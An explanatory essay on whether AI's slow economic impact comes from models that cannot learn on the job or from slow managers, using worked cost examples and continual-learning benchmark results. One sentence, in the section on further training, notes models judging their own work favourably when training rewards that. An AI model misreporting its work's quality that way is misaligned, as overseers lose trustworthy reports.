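# Slow-learning AI models or slow managers: what holds back AI's effect on the economy

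## What the disagreement is about

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems that read and write text. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, told the school's business publication, Knowledge at Wharton, that about a billion people used generative AI every week by the end of 2025. Large firms have changed far less than that number might suggest, and people who follow AI closely disagree about why. Some blame the models, which don't get better at a job by doing it the way a new employee does. Others think the models are already good enough, and that managers keep them away from the work that matters out of habit, caution and a lack of ideas.

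The two views differ on whether existing AI systems would still transform the economy if all progress in AI stopped today. Mollick has long held that they would. In *The Present Future*, a 2024 essay about systems of the GPT-4 class, he expected years of change even if development stopped there. At the end of 2025 he spoke of "10 years of disruption". By September 2026 he held, in *The Overhang*, that the newest models were "already enough for transformative impact in large sections of the economy". The title refers to the capability overhang, the gap between what released models can do and what their users get from them. His claim has hardly changed in two years while the models have improved enormously, so one could think it was wrong in 2024 but is correct today.

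Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gave a more specific version in 2025 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* Bricken argued that even if progress totally stalled, people should expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years. He said the work is valuable enough, and data about it easy enough to collect, that automating it would pay "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed and said today's algorithms suffice if developers have enough of the right kinds of data.

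That condition changes the thought experiment. Mollick imagines people making better use of models that are no longer improved. Bricken and Douglas assume that methods stop improving but developers keep training models on new data, one office task at a time. They base their prediction on comparing the cost of collecting that data with the salaries firms pay for the same tasks, so it doesn't depend on a particular view of managers.

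Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, rejected both versions. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which Patel means, roughly, AI that could fully automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs.) Patel argued that it is hard to get normal humanlike labour out of language models because they do not learn on the job, and that this, rather than management being "too stodgy", is why the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, are not rebuilding their workflows around them. In Patel's view, more training data would make little difference to office work unless models began to learn on the job. Six months later, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* repeated the point and dismissed the appeal to slow diffusion (the spread of a technology through firms, together with the reorganisation that makes it productive) as "cope" for missing capabilities.

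The disagreement is partly about what "transformative" means. In June 2025, Patel used the internet as his standard, arguing that existing systems would not change the economy more than it had. Bricken's standard was the automation of white-collar tasks, which would be a much larger change. Patel also guessed that less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stalled, though most people would consider a loss close to 25 percent an upheaval. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, noted that the word has no consensus definition and thought Patel was wrong under any reasonable one. The debate also blurs the difference between tasks and jobs. Bricken predicted the automation of tasks, and Patel agrees that many tasks will be automated but doubts that a model that handles many of an employee's tasks can replace the employee.

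### What a model keeps and what it loses

A language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are useless before training. In the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous amount of text, predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. A training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Bricken described this as a very dense reward, since every token provides some signal.

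Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts whole tasks, and the training program strengthens whatever tends to lead to success. This provides less feedback than the earlier training, because a long attempt may be judged only once, at the end. But the feedback can be very reliable for mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked, and for code, which can be run against tests. Nobody has an equivalent test for a great essay. Douglas gave the clear feedback available for code as part of the reason why models had improved faster at software than at other work.

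Once a developer releases the model, its weights normally stay fixed, so a customer's corrections on Monday don't change the weights it runs on the next day. Feeding those corrections back into the model is difficult, partly because ordinary use makes poor training material. Douglas said that when Claude's code is 90 percent right, he may close the suggestion and copy out the part he wants. A training system that counted this as a rejection would penalize code that was mostly right. Approval can also mislead, since users give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them.

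Models do adapt through what researchers call in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from a few examples in its context window and follows it. The context window holds everything the model takes into account at a given moment, including the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the model's own earlier output, up to a maximum length. Patel described writing an essay with a model passage by passage. The first suggestions were bad, but they improved after Patel rewrote a paragraph and showed the model the result. When the session ended, the model lost what it had picked up about Patel's style.

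Developers have built programs that carry information forward by writing notes about a user's preferences and adding them to later prompts, or by condensing a long session into a summary and continuing from it. The model loses whatever the summary omits. Patel complained that the programming tool Claude Code would undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary had left out the explanation for it. Patel finds that models lack continual learning, which is lasting improvement from experience after release, like that of an employee over months in a job. In 2025, Douglas treated it as an open question whether a capable model with good notes would be enough, or whether the model's weights had to change for each use.

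Much of the talk about replacing workers concerns agents. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a terminal, the window in which programmers type commands. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it, the result goes into the context window, and the model chooses its next step. An agent can therefore look for information that nobody gave it, which a model in a plain chat cannot do. But it also needs passwords, permissions and a safe place to work, which the employer must provide. Bricken thought that many of the practical obstacles in 2025 were of this sort, and depended on whether "the pipes" were connected. So when a trial fails, it may be hard to tell whether the model or the firm was responsible.

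### Using AI and rebuilding a firm around it

Surveys of AI in business tend to group together three different situations, because a company in any of them can truthfully say that it uses AI. At an insurance company, for example, employees may use a chatbot to polish their emails. Or the company may have put a model into a core process, so that the model handles every incoming claim before a person sees it. Or it may have reorganized around AI, with different departments, different jobs and new rules about who approves what.

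Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on rival forecasts of AI, similarly distinguishes adoption, where people choose to use a product, from diffusion, where processes, organisational structures, laws and norms change. In the view it describes, developers also depend on feedback from real use, so slow diffusion can hold back the technology itself. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) gives an example of adoption without diffusion. A company that gives 10,000 people a powerful AI each has "10,000 private AI accounts" and no advantage as an organisation.

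Published figures on how many companies have adopted AI depend heavily on wording. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in October 2025 that less than one-tenth of American companies, and no more than a quarter of information-technology companies, had begun to incorporate AI meaningfully into their workflows. Deloitte's 2026 *State of AI in the Enterprise* reported that one-third of organisations were already using AI to deeply transform core processes or business models. Deloitte's share is more than three times as large as the Inquirer's overall figure, even though its description is more demanding. The later date may account for some of the gap, and the rest probably comes from who answered and what executives are willing to call a deep transformation. Neither figure helps much with the dispute, because one would expect few firms to have transformed their work whether the models were too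 weak or the managers too slow.

### When one limit binds

A constraint is binding when loosening it would raise output now, while loosening the others would do little. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) uses a car to explain a related idea, the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model. Some of the car's parts could withstand 300 miles an hour, but its top speed depends on the parts that could not.

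Suppose that the insurance company receives 1,000 claims a day. The model can settle 400 of them correctly, and the company has the staff and procedures to pass 500 to the model. The number settled correctly depends on whether the company can tell in advance which claims the model can settle. If it can, the 500 will include all 400 of those claims, and output is the lesser of the two numbers. If it can't tell and picks 500 at random, the model will settle about 40 percent of them, or 200, and output follows the product of the two shares, 40 percent and 50 percent.

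| | Model can settle | Company passes on | Settled, well sorted (lesser) | Settled, picked at random (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 500 | 400 | 200 |
| Better model | 600 | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| Better-organised company | 400 | 700 | 400 | 280 |
| Both | 600 | 700 | 600 | 420 |

With good sorting, only one thing limits output at a time. At first this is the model, so reorganising the company doesn't raise output. Once the model can settle 600 claims, the company's procedures become the limit, and reorganising them starts to raise output. With random picking, both limits matter at once, and a 10 percent improvement in either number raises output by 10 percent. Real firms presumably fall somewhere in between. Mollick argues that only experts in a field can see where AI succeeds and fails in it. If that is right, some firms would be much better at sorting than others.

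The example shows why "held back only by managers" is a much stronger claim than "held back partly by managers". One company that reorganised and got more out of the same model is enough to show that managers are part of the problem. Showing that they are the whole problem would require evidence that a better model would add nothing at a company that made no other changes. The claim that models are the only limit is similarly strong, because it implies that the best-run company in the world would get little more out of them than an ordinary one.

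A low number in the company's column also doesn't prove that its managers are slow. Managerial inertia is delay in adopting something that would already be profitable. Reorganisation has costs too, and a manager who waits because of them may be acting sensibly. The two columns are not independent, because a company can redesign the work so that more of it suits the model. Mowshowitz expects people to do this, building around what models can do instead of giving up when a model does not fit a "human-shaped" hole. The writer David Shapiro, replying to Patel in late 2025, likewise denied that industry is waiting for a "drop-in" worker. Patel's test is whether a model can take over an employee's job more or less as it stands. A model could fail that test and still be worth a great deal to a company willing to change the job.

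Other factors may also matter more than how slowly models learn or managers act. Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes the spread in forecasts about AI and jobs to a longer list of unknowns, including the price of models and how well they substitute for labour. Conversable Economist considers a hypothetical case in which AI makes all software free, and notes that software spending is only about 2 percent of the American economy.

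### What each side grants

Patel thinks the models are useful. In his June 2025 essay, he called them magical and accepted that they would automate many tasks. In his December essay, he made an exception for coding, where he said AI was already providing a lot of value, and he expected model companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work.

Patel has since come to expect superintelligence much sooner. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. That prediction concerns what will happen once AI automates AI research, so it doesn't affect the question about stalled progress. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel still maintained that weak learning makes current models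 less useful at work, writing that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor" even though it can solve famous open problems in mathematics.

One can also agree with Patel about managers but disagree with him about learning. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose comments Mowshowitz reprinted, doubted in 2025 that existing models would bring massive white-collar automation. But he thought something other than their inability to learn on the job limited them at most useful tasks. In software, in his view, they were often just confused or bad at working through many steps. So even good evidence that the models, not managers, are holding back AI's economic effect would not by itself show that the cause is their lack of continual learning.

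On the other side, Douglas conceded in 2025 that there was no evidence that models learn from as few examples as people do, and said that learning on the job would be preferable. Mowshowitz agreed that nobody had solved continual learning yet. Mollick says that the newest models can do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed". That is a demanding condition, since his own projects with them had visible flaws, and he knew the subjects well enough to notice when the AI went wrong. He also grants that models handle groups of people badly, a weakness that better management may not cure. He writes that they miss unstated rules about rank and about who decides, and that they go back to whoever started a task when they should ask somebody else.

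## The argument that models learn too slowly to replace workers

Patel's claim about the Fortune 500 rests on a view of why employers pay people at all. Patel never numbered the steps, but the June 2025 essay and its December 2025 successor together make this argument:

1. Workers are valuable mainly because they build up context and correct themselves, and less because of their raw intelligence.
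2. Language models do not keep the lessons they pick up in a job.
3. Prompts, notes, summaries and custom training do not make up for this.
4. So even a firm that is keen to use models cannot get employee-like labour out of them.
5. So the transformation of large firms has to wait until models can learn on the job.

Neither conclusion follows from the claims before it. A firm may profit from a model that never improves if its mistakes are cheap to fix. And an economy might change a great deal without any AI that resembles an employee. Several of Patel's critics accept that models don't learn on the job but still reject the conclusion about the economy.

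### What employers pay for

Patel's evidence comes from running a podcast. By June 2025, Patel had probably spent over a hundred hours building small language model tools for post-production work, such as making automatic transcripts readable and finding clips to post on Twitter. These tasks are short and self-contained, and their inputs and outputs are text, so they should suit a language model very well. Patel rated the models 5 out of 10 at them and called that impressive, but still hired a person to do the transcripts.

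Patel's editors had an advantage over the model because they improved with experience, while the model was the same on its hundredth transcript as on its first. The editors had "noticed a lot of small things themselves" about what the audience responds to and what Patel likes, and had thought about how to work better.

Patel's December 2025 essay adds an example from a laboratory. At a dinner with Patel and an AI researcher, a biologist said that AI would struggle with part of her work, which is to look at slides and decide whether a dot is a macrophage (an immune cell that swallows microbes and debris) or only looks like one. The researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel doesn't dispute that but argues that it wouldn't be worthwhile. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, so somebody would have to build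 one training pipeline for this laboratory's macrophages and another for its next small task. A human assistant can learn from a few remarks by a colleague. Patel thinks that ordinary jobs contain a hundred things a day that require judgment or knowledge picked up at work, and that these change from day to day.

The argument is about the cost of teaching, so it holds even if a model could learn any single task in the laboratory. The obvious reply is that people are expensive to teach too. Mowshowitz points out that many employees cost more than they produce for years. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and then a residency that hospitals run at a loss. He also cites an estimate by the model Claude Opus that people spend one hour learning for every two hours they work, with slightly less than half of that learning done on the job. A model's guess is weak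 evidence, but the general point doesn't depend on it.

Still, a laboratory that hires a graduate pays only for training specific to the workplace, not for the degree. Universities provide general training that many employers use, much as an AI developer spreads the cost of training a model over all its customers. Patel thinks the workplace-specific training is much cheaper to give to people than to models.

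Mowshowitz calls Patel a "99th percentile performer" and suspects that most hours of white-collar work are much less bespoke than work on such a podcast. Matt Reardon, whose reply Mowshowitz reprinted, accused Patel of assuming that the work one is close to is harder than average to automate. This is a fair objection to the podcast as evidence, since editing for a particular host is largely a matter of that host's taste. It is a weaker objection to the macrophage example, because sorting dots on a slide is routine work that still depends on how one laboratory does things. Neither side has measured how many hours of work depend on learning on the job, so the claim that workers are valuable *mainly* for such learning remains a plausible generalisation from a few cases.

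### Whether written notes can replace practice

Many researchers agree that models don't retain what they learn. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about this on the podcast, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. The researcher Andrew Lampinen's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) describes a growing sense that this is among the widest gaps between people and AI. There is more dispute over whether anything can substitute for the missing ability.

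Patel argues by analogy that notes cannot teach a language model a skill. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening, and adjusting. Patel imagines a teacher who instead sends each pupil away at the first mistake, writes down in detail what went wrong, and gives the notes to the next pupil, who has to play Charlie Parker without any practice. When that pupil fails, the teacher improves the notes for the one after. Patel says that no child will ever learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes become, and that users have no other way to teach a language model, which starts each session like a new pupil.

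The analogy fits some kinds of work better than others. Playing an instrument is a bodily skill that is hard to describe in words. A model that edits transcripts is less of a beginner than a new saxophone student, because it has already processed a vast amount of edited text, and much of what it lacks is information about one client. "Keep the guest's jokes and cut the false starts" is an instruction a new editor could follow on the first day. Choosing the clip that listeners will share is more like playing the saxophone, since even a good editor might find it hard to explain how to do it.

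Mowshowitz doubts the analogy even on its own terms. The teacher's notes can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, with far more material for the pupil to look up. The teacher can also send in the same pupil, in the same state of mind, as many times as needed, and build tools for the pupil to use. Mowshowitz is confident that, with enough work, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. He may be right, but he partly concedes Patel's point that an employer doesn't need a team of engineers to teach a person each new task.

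Mowshowitz also made easier, more practical suggestions. He called the loss of Patel's writing style between sessions a "Skill Issue", slang for a failure that is the user's fault. If a few rewritten paragraphs are enough to convey the style, the user can save such examples and supply them at the start of every session. To stop a coding tool from undoing an optimisation, he suggested writing a comment in the code to explain why the optimisation is there, as programmers already do for human colleagues. He admitted that he didn't know whether this worked with models yet.

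The technology writer Daniel Miessler made the charge of inexperience more bluntly in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI* (2025). He wrote that most of the AI enthusiasts he knows use the tools for a hundred hours every week or two and have well over 10,000 hours of experience. He called losing one's preferences at the end of each session "Level 0 of the AI skill tree", because built-in memory features already carried them over. Miessler agreed that AI couldn't yet fully replace a high-end video editor.

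Miessler is right that a stored preference can remain after the window closes. But a file recording that a client likes short sentences is much less than six months of improvement at a job. His figure of ten thousand hours, about five years of full-time work, also weakens the case for blaming managers. If good results took close to that much practice, most firms would face a large adjustment cost (the cost of reorganising work around the technology), and delay could be sensible.

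Some people get results from notes with much less effort. In *Our Bitter Lesson About Work*, Nicholas Zinner (2026) describes a year of noticing which corrections an AI's work kept needing, writing them down as instructions, and testing the instructions until the agent got things right. For slides, Zinner supplied the company template, the brand book and an example presentation, and this worked. Colleagues then began sending round good slides too, although as far as Zinner knew they weren't using any such materials. This is one person's impression of one office. If newer models were the reason, the developers had made the notes less necessary by training everyone's model to design better slides, and no model had learned anything in that office.

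Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in 2025 that nobody had given notes a proper trial. He knew of no one who had digitised all the relevant context of their job in a form that a model could easily read. Lambert had never tried giving a model everything published in Interconnects, although by one model's estimate it came to only 500,000 tokens and would have fitted into an existing context window. He therefore called continual learning, as Patel describes it, "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He thought that better memory features and connections to a user's other files would produce something indistinguishable from learning, and agreed with Patel that models without such features were hopeless at continual learning.

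Programming is the best evidence for Lambert's view. In early 2026 Patel raised the case of the video editors with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei answered that coding agents manage without learning on the job. A new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, while the agent reads the code into its context window and starts work. He said the model's unfamiliarity with the code is not among the main complaints he sees about Claude Code. Anthropic sells Claude Code, but the explanation doesn't depend on trusting the company. Patel replied that programming is special because the code serves as a written memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his view that reading is enough where the knowledge is written down.

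They could both be right. If so, the question for any other job is how much of an experienced employee's knowledge is written down, or could be with reasonable effort. An insurer presumably has its rules for settling claims on file, but it may have no record of why one senior manager keeps overruling them.

Even complete notes have to fit in a model's context window. Patel's June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the optimists' case fairly. They argue that if employees take six months to become useful, a model could perhaps hold six months of work in its context window. Amodei had estimated that a million tokens amounts to days or weeks of human reading, and Patel had asked him about windows of 10 million or even 100 million tokens.

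The trouble is memory. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Patel calculated that Llama 3 70B, an older open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, needs 320 kilobytes of cache per token. A million tokens would then take 320 gigabytes, and 100 million would take 32 terabytes, for a single worker. Training stores far less per token. The same model's weights hold 16 bits each, and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 0.075 bits per token of training text. The KV cache uses roughly 35 million times as much.

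Patel concludes from this that lasting learning has to go back into the weights. People also keep a few intuitions from their work and forget the rest. However, the storage figures come from one model, and Patel notes that researchers already have several working methods for shrinking the cache. Amodei regards longer context as an engineering problem rather than a research problem. The figures show that six months of raw experience would take a lot of memory to store, but they don't rule out storing a well-chosen selection of it.

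### Training the model instead

A firm can also pay to train the model further on the firm's own work, which changes the weights. Patel accepts that this is possible but thinks it too clumsy to count as learning. Patel argues that the video editors would never have become so good if someone had needed to build a separate reinforcement-learning environment (a practice task with automatic scoring) for each part of their job. A smarter model could conceivably take a general remark such as "this drags in the middle", invent its own practice problems and train on them, but Patel thought this sounded really hard.

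Greenblatt, whose comments Mowshowitz reprinted, thought the two kinds of learning differed only in degree. In his view, people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and then adjust, and reinforcement learning does much the same. Models are worse at it because they judge their own work less reliably, especially when training rewards them for judging it favourably, and because they learn less from each attempt. Greenblatt thought a simple round of fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired result) with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks. If he was right, Patel needed an easy-to-use product for this kind of training, which nobody had made, more than a scientific breakthrough.

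But a difference of degree can be very large. In another Dwarkesh Podcast essay of June 2026, Patel put people at thousands to millions of times more sample efficient than models, meaning that they need that many times fewer examples to learn something. Larger models alone would not close the gap. The argument uses a formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law, which estimates a model's prediction error as

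error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The two fractions are separate. Making the model infinitely large removes the one with N in it and leaves the one with D. If the developer had originally balanced the two sensibly, Patel calculates, an infinite model would reach the same error with only about ten times less data. Ten is very little when the gap is at least a thousand.

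This matters for a single firm because it has few examples. Models can learn from live use when a developer pools the experience of many customers. Cursor, a program for writing code, has an autocomplete feature that learns from which suggested edits people accept. Patel reports that it handles over 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective. He had not seen a model learn different things for different users in this way. A person may learn a lot from a single session that contains too little data to train a better model.

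Pooling also suggests an objection to this argument. Even if models could learn on the job, it would be wasteful for each copy to learn the same skill at every company when the developer could train it in once for everybody. AI companies already buy practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel agrees that this makes sense for common tools, but thinks people underrate how many of the skills in most jobs are specific to a company. For example, a developer could train models to read repair bills for every insurance company, but no developer will train them to know which local garages pad their bills.

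Amodei offered a different defence of the practice environments in the same interview, telling Patel that they are meant to provide enough variety for the model to generalise, not to cover every skill. The earliest GPT model learned from a narrow collection of text and did poorly outside it. Its successor learned from a broad sample of the web and could sensibly continue a list of house sizes and prices that it had never seen. A reader commenting on the December essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggested testing whether models that train in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster once they are in use, with no further training. If they do, the laborious preparation that Patel takes as a sign of poor learning may be how models come to learn well.

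Patel questions how far that can go. A developer can run a thousand copies of an agent on the same programming task, from the same starting point, and reinforce whatever succeeds, but nobody can rerun a court case or an election that way. Patel argues that for such work, the useful information appears only in the real world and in small amounts, so a model must be able to learn from little information.

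### What it costs to use a model that never improves

Even if Patel is right up to this point and a firm can do nothing to make its model learn, the firm shouldn't necessarily hire a person instead. The better choice depends on how much the model's mistakes cost, as an example with invented figures shows.

A company has a pile of transcripts to edit. A person charges $30 for each one. Someone also has to correct the person's work, which costs $20 for the first transcript and less as the person learns: $20/√n for the nth, or $10 for the 4th and $2 for the 100th. A model costs only $1 a transcript, but correcting its work costs $35 every time. After n transcripts, the totals are:

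person: 30n + 20 × (1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n)

model: 36n

| Transcripts | Person | Model, $35 of correction | Model, $10 of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $36 | $11 |
| 11 | $436 | $396 | $121 |
| 34 | $1,226 | $1,224 | $374 |
| 35 | $1,259 | $1,260 | $385 |
| 400 | $12,771 | $14,400 | $4,400 |

If each of the model's transcripts needs $35 of correction, the person costs less per transcript from the 12th on. By then, the person has cost about $40 more in total, so the model remains cheaper overall until the 35th transcript. Over 400 transcripts, the model costs $14,400 and the person about $12,770.

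A short pilot would mislead this company. After 20 transcripts, the model has cost $720 and the person about $752, so a manager who trusted the pilot would choose the model and lose about $1,630 over the full 400. The manager would have been too enthusiastic about the model, not too slow to adopt it. If the company later dropped the model, though, outsiders might think it was being too cautious.

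If correcting the model's work costs only $10 per transcript, the person's learning hardly matters. The model does all 400 transcripts for $4,400, roughly a third of the person's price, without improving. The model is cheaper at any volume as long as correction costs no more than $29, which is the $30 fee minus the model's $1 cost. Above $49, the model is more expensive from the first transcript, so nobody would run a pilot. The answer depends on who learns only when correction costs between $29 and $49. Slow learning therefore prevents a model from replacing a worker only where the cost of checking and fixing its work stays close to the wage it saves.

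The same figures show when it is worth teaching the model by hand. Suppose $2,000 spent on examples and well-tested instructions would cut the correction cost from $35 to $25. Including that preparation, the model becomes cheaper than the person at about the 327th transcript, so the preparation is worth paying for if the company has 400 transcripts to do, but not if it has 200. Patel's macrophage argument is that most jobs consist of tasks too small and too particular to be repeated that many times. The reply about training once for everybody is that a developer with 1,000 customers who all need the same thing can spread the $2,000 over them, at $2 each.

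Real work is less tidy. Employees leave and take what they have learned with them. If a new person took over after every 100 transcripts, the human total would rise to about $13,490, still below the model's. Some mistakes are also hard to see. Accountants at a prestigious firm once left out Mowshowitz's city tax, and he caught it only because he read the forms himself. If checking means redoing the work, the correction cost will be high for both a model and an unproven employee.

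The assumption that the model never improves is too harsh over a longer period, because developers release new models. In the early 2026 interview with Amodei, Patel said that models did perhaps "a seven-out-of-ten job" of finding the best clips in a transcript. That is higher than the 5 out of 10 for podcast tasks in general about eight months earlier, and Patel did not have to teach the models anything to get the improvement. A company that waits for the next model gets a lower correction cost without any learning or teaching of its own. But Patel was still hiring people for the job, so the remaining mistakes were evidently still too expensive, or perhaps too tiresome, to fix.

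### From one job to a whole economy

The argument is weakest where it moves from saying that models can't be employees to saying that firms won't be transformed, since firms can redesign work around what models do well. Lambert compared the models to aircraft, writing that the AI industry is no longer trying to build a bird but wants to turn the Wright brothers' machine, which it already has, into a Boeing 737. Amodei told Patel that existing methods were enough to generate trillions of dollars in revenue without models learning on the job. Patel remained "a bit skeptical" that huge changes would come without such learning.

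Another reader of the December essay commented on the podcast's site that Claude Code took serious engineering to build, and that the same models would have added much less value to programming through an ordinary chat window. Someone who had seen only the chat window might have concluded that the models were no use for programming, and people may be making the same mistake today about other kinds of office work for which nobody has built an equivalent tool. The reader added that Claude Code, though useful, would be useless as an autonomous employee.

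Patel's estimate that less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would be lost if progress stopped depends on this step too. Patel gave no calculation for it, only the argument that a model which handles many subtasks still can't serve as an employee. But employers can regroup the remaining work. If a model did 60 percent of the work of ten editors, the rest would fill four full-time jobs, and the employer might cut six editors even though the model couldn't do the whole of any editor's job. Regrouping would be harder if each editor worked on a different programme and knew things about it that the others didn't. The estimate therefore depends on how much of the remaining work consists of local knowledge, which is also what nobody has measured in the dispute over what makes workers valuable.

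Patel's own office is a small example of this division of labour. A sponsor's message on the page for a September 2026 episode, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, describes how his team uses an agent called Grok Bot. When the editor posts a rough cut of an interview, the agent opens the transcript and matches Patel's notes to the exact moments they refer to. The message is advertising copy, so it isn't reliable evidence of how well the agent performs, but even it describes the editor as making the cut.

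Patel's new forecast of superintelligence in November 2026 did not change this view of current models at work. AI had just solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward, and Patel said it took 88 hours. When a reader asked whether Patel had a real job that involved using these systems every day, Patel replied that GPT-6 was still a narrow intelligence: "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor."

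## Whether current models learn from experience

In 2025, the evidence that models don't retain what they learn on a job came mostly from heavy users. During 2026, several research groups tested the claim by giving models a series of related tasks and checking whether doing the earlier ones improved performance on the later ones. The results changed a good deal within the year, and they also depend on the method used to give a model memory.

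### How a model can keep a lesson

The CLE Team, the researchers behind a test called the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), describe all the methods with one formula:

(new θ, new s) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for whatever the system keeps outside the weights, and e for the latest experience, such as a failed command or a customer's correction. The procedure U updates θ and s. A released model normally has a fixed θ, so the system can learn only by changing s. The harness, the program that carries out the model's commands and fills its context window, maintains s.

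The simplest harness adds every task, attempt and result to the context window, so the model reads all ten earlier tasks before it starts the eleventh. Nothing is left out, so any detail that turns out to be relevant to the new task is still available. But the window eventually fills up, and the customer pays for the model to process more text with each new task.

A model can also keep notes in a file, which it updates after each step. The harness puts the file at the start of the next prompt. Notes take less space than the full history, but the model has to predict what will be useful before it sees the next task.

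With an automatic memory store, software selects what to save and retrieve. A tool such as Mem0 extracts short statements from each step, saves them, and later searches for the ones most relevant to the current step. The store can hold far more than a context window, but the search can miss a lesson that doesn't look relevant, and the model then works without it.

Summarizing the history, which programmers call compaction, happens only when the history gets too long. The summary can lose important details, as happened to Patel in Claude Code.

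Further training can instead store the lesson in the model's weights, where it takes up no room in the context window. The difficulty is that the same weights hold everything else the model knows.

A toy model with two weights shows how learning a new task can make a model fail an old one. Suppose the old task requires the weights to add up to 10, and training has set both to 5. The new task requires the first weight to be 8. Training on the new task alone raises the first weight to 8 and leaves the second at 5, because nothing in the new examples involves the second weight. The sum is now 13, so the model fails the old task. Weights of 8 and 2 would have suited both tasks, but the new training included no old examples to push the second weight down.

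Researchers have known about this problem since 1989 and call it catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. In the toy model, replay would lead to 8 and 2. Other methods discourage changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or add new weights for the new material. Replay is easier for a developer than for a customer, who usually doesn't have the text the model was originally trained on.

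Google researchers combined several of these ideas in a 2026 method they call sleep. The model first works with what it holds in short-term memory. In a separate phase, training transfers that material into a larger set of weights, so there is room for new knowledge and it need not overwrite the old. The model also generates practice examples and trains on them.

### The same tasks with and without a memory

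A strong model may do well on its fortieth task without having learned anything from the earlier ones. To separate ability from learning, *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested each system on the same tasks both with whatever it had kept from earlier tasks and with a fresh start every time.

The test covers six domains: software engineering, monitoring of radio signals, disease studies, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. The tasks in each domain share something that a model can't know from training and has to discover. In the database test, for example, a model answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon reviews with obscure labels. The database records electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars. The model can make up to 15 queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and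 change formats, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

They measure learning by normalised gain:

normalised gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, it has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, which is 25 percent. Going from 0.80 to 0.95 also adds 0.15, but that is a gain of 75 percent because only 0.20 was left to gain. If the history lowers the system's score, the gain is negative.

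The best system in the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history, gained 25.4 percent. The public leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page gives 24.1 percent for the same system. These are the paper's figures for eight of the twelve systems:

| What the system keeps | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| History with summaries (Claude Code) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
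| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Memory store (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| History with summaries (Codex) | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| Playbook of lessons (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats tools designed for memory. Their results support this for notes, with both models, and for ACE, which cost more than any other system and gained little, but not clearly for Mem0. They ran Mem0 only with GPT-5.4, where it tied with the full history. Snorkel AI's leaderboard puts Mem0 ahead, at 22.4 percent against 18.9, but that gap is smaller than the margin of error for GPT-5.4 with its full history, which is about 9 points.

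Results also varied widely between domains, which the averages don't show. The best system improved clearly at sales forecasting and radio monitoring but hardly at all at poker, software or disease studies. The software score is consistent with two explanations. One is that a coding agent loses little by starting afresh because, as Amodei points out, it can simply read the code. The other is that the agent learned useful things but failed to use them.

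Models often kept a wrong early conclusion even when feedback contradicted it. Asawa and colleagues also looked separately at the first task after each change in conditions, where a system has to rely on what it learned before. GPT-5.4 with its full history and ACE both showed almost no gain on these tasks. Their gains came from repeating tasks under the same conditions, so they may improve little at the kind of work Patel describes, which changes from day to day.

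There is no human baseline yet, although Snorkel AI says it is working on one for some of the tasks. Without it, nobody can tell whether 25 percent is poor, because a new employee wouldn't reach the maximum either. Even a partial gain could matter to an employer. In the earlier transcript example, cutting the $35 of corrections by a quarter would bring them to about $26, below the $29 at which the model is cheaper than the person at any volume.

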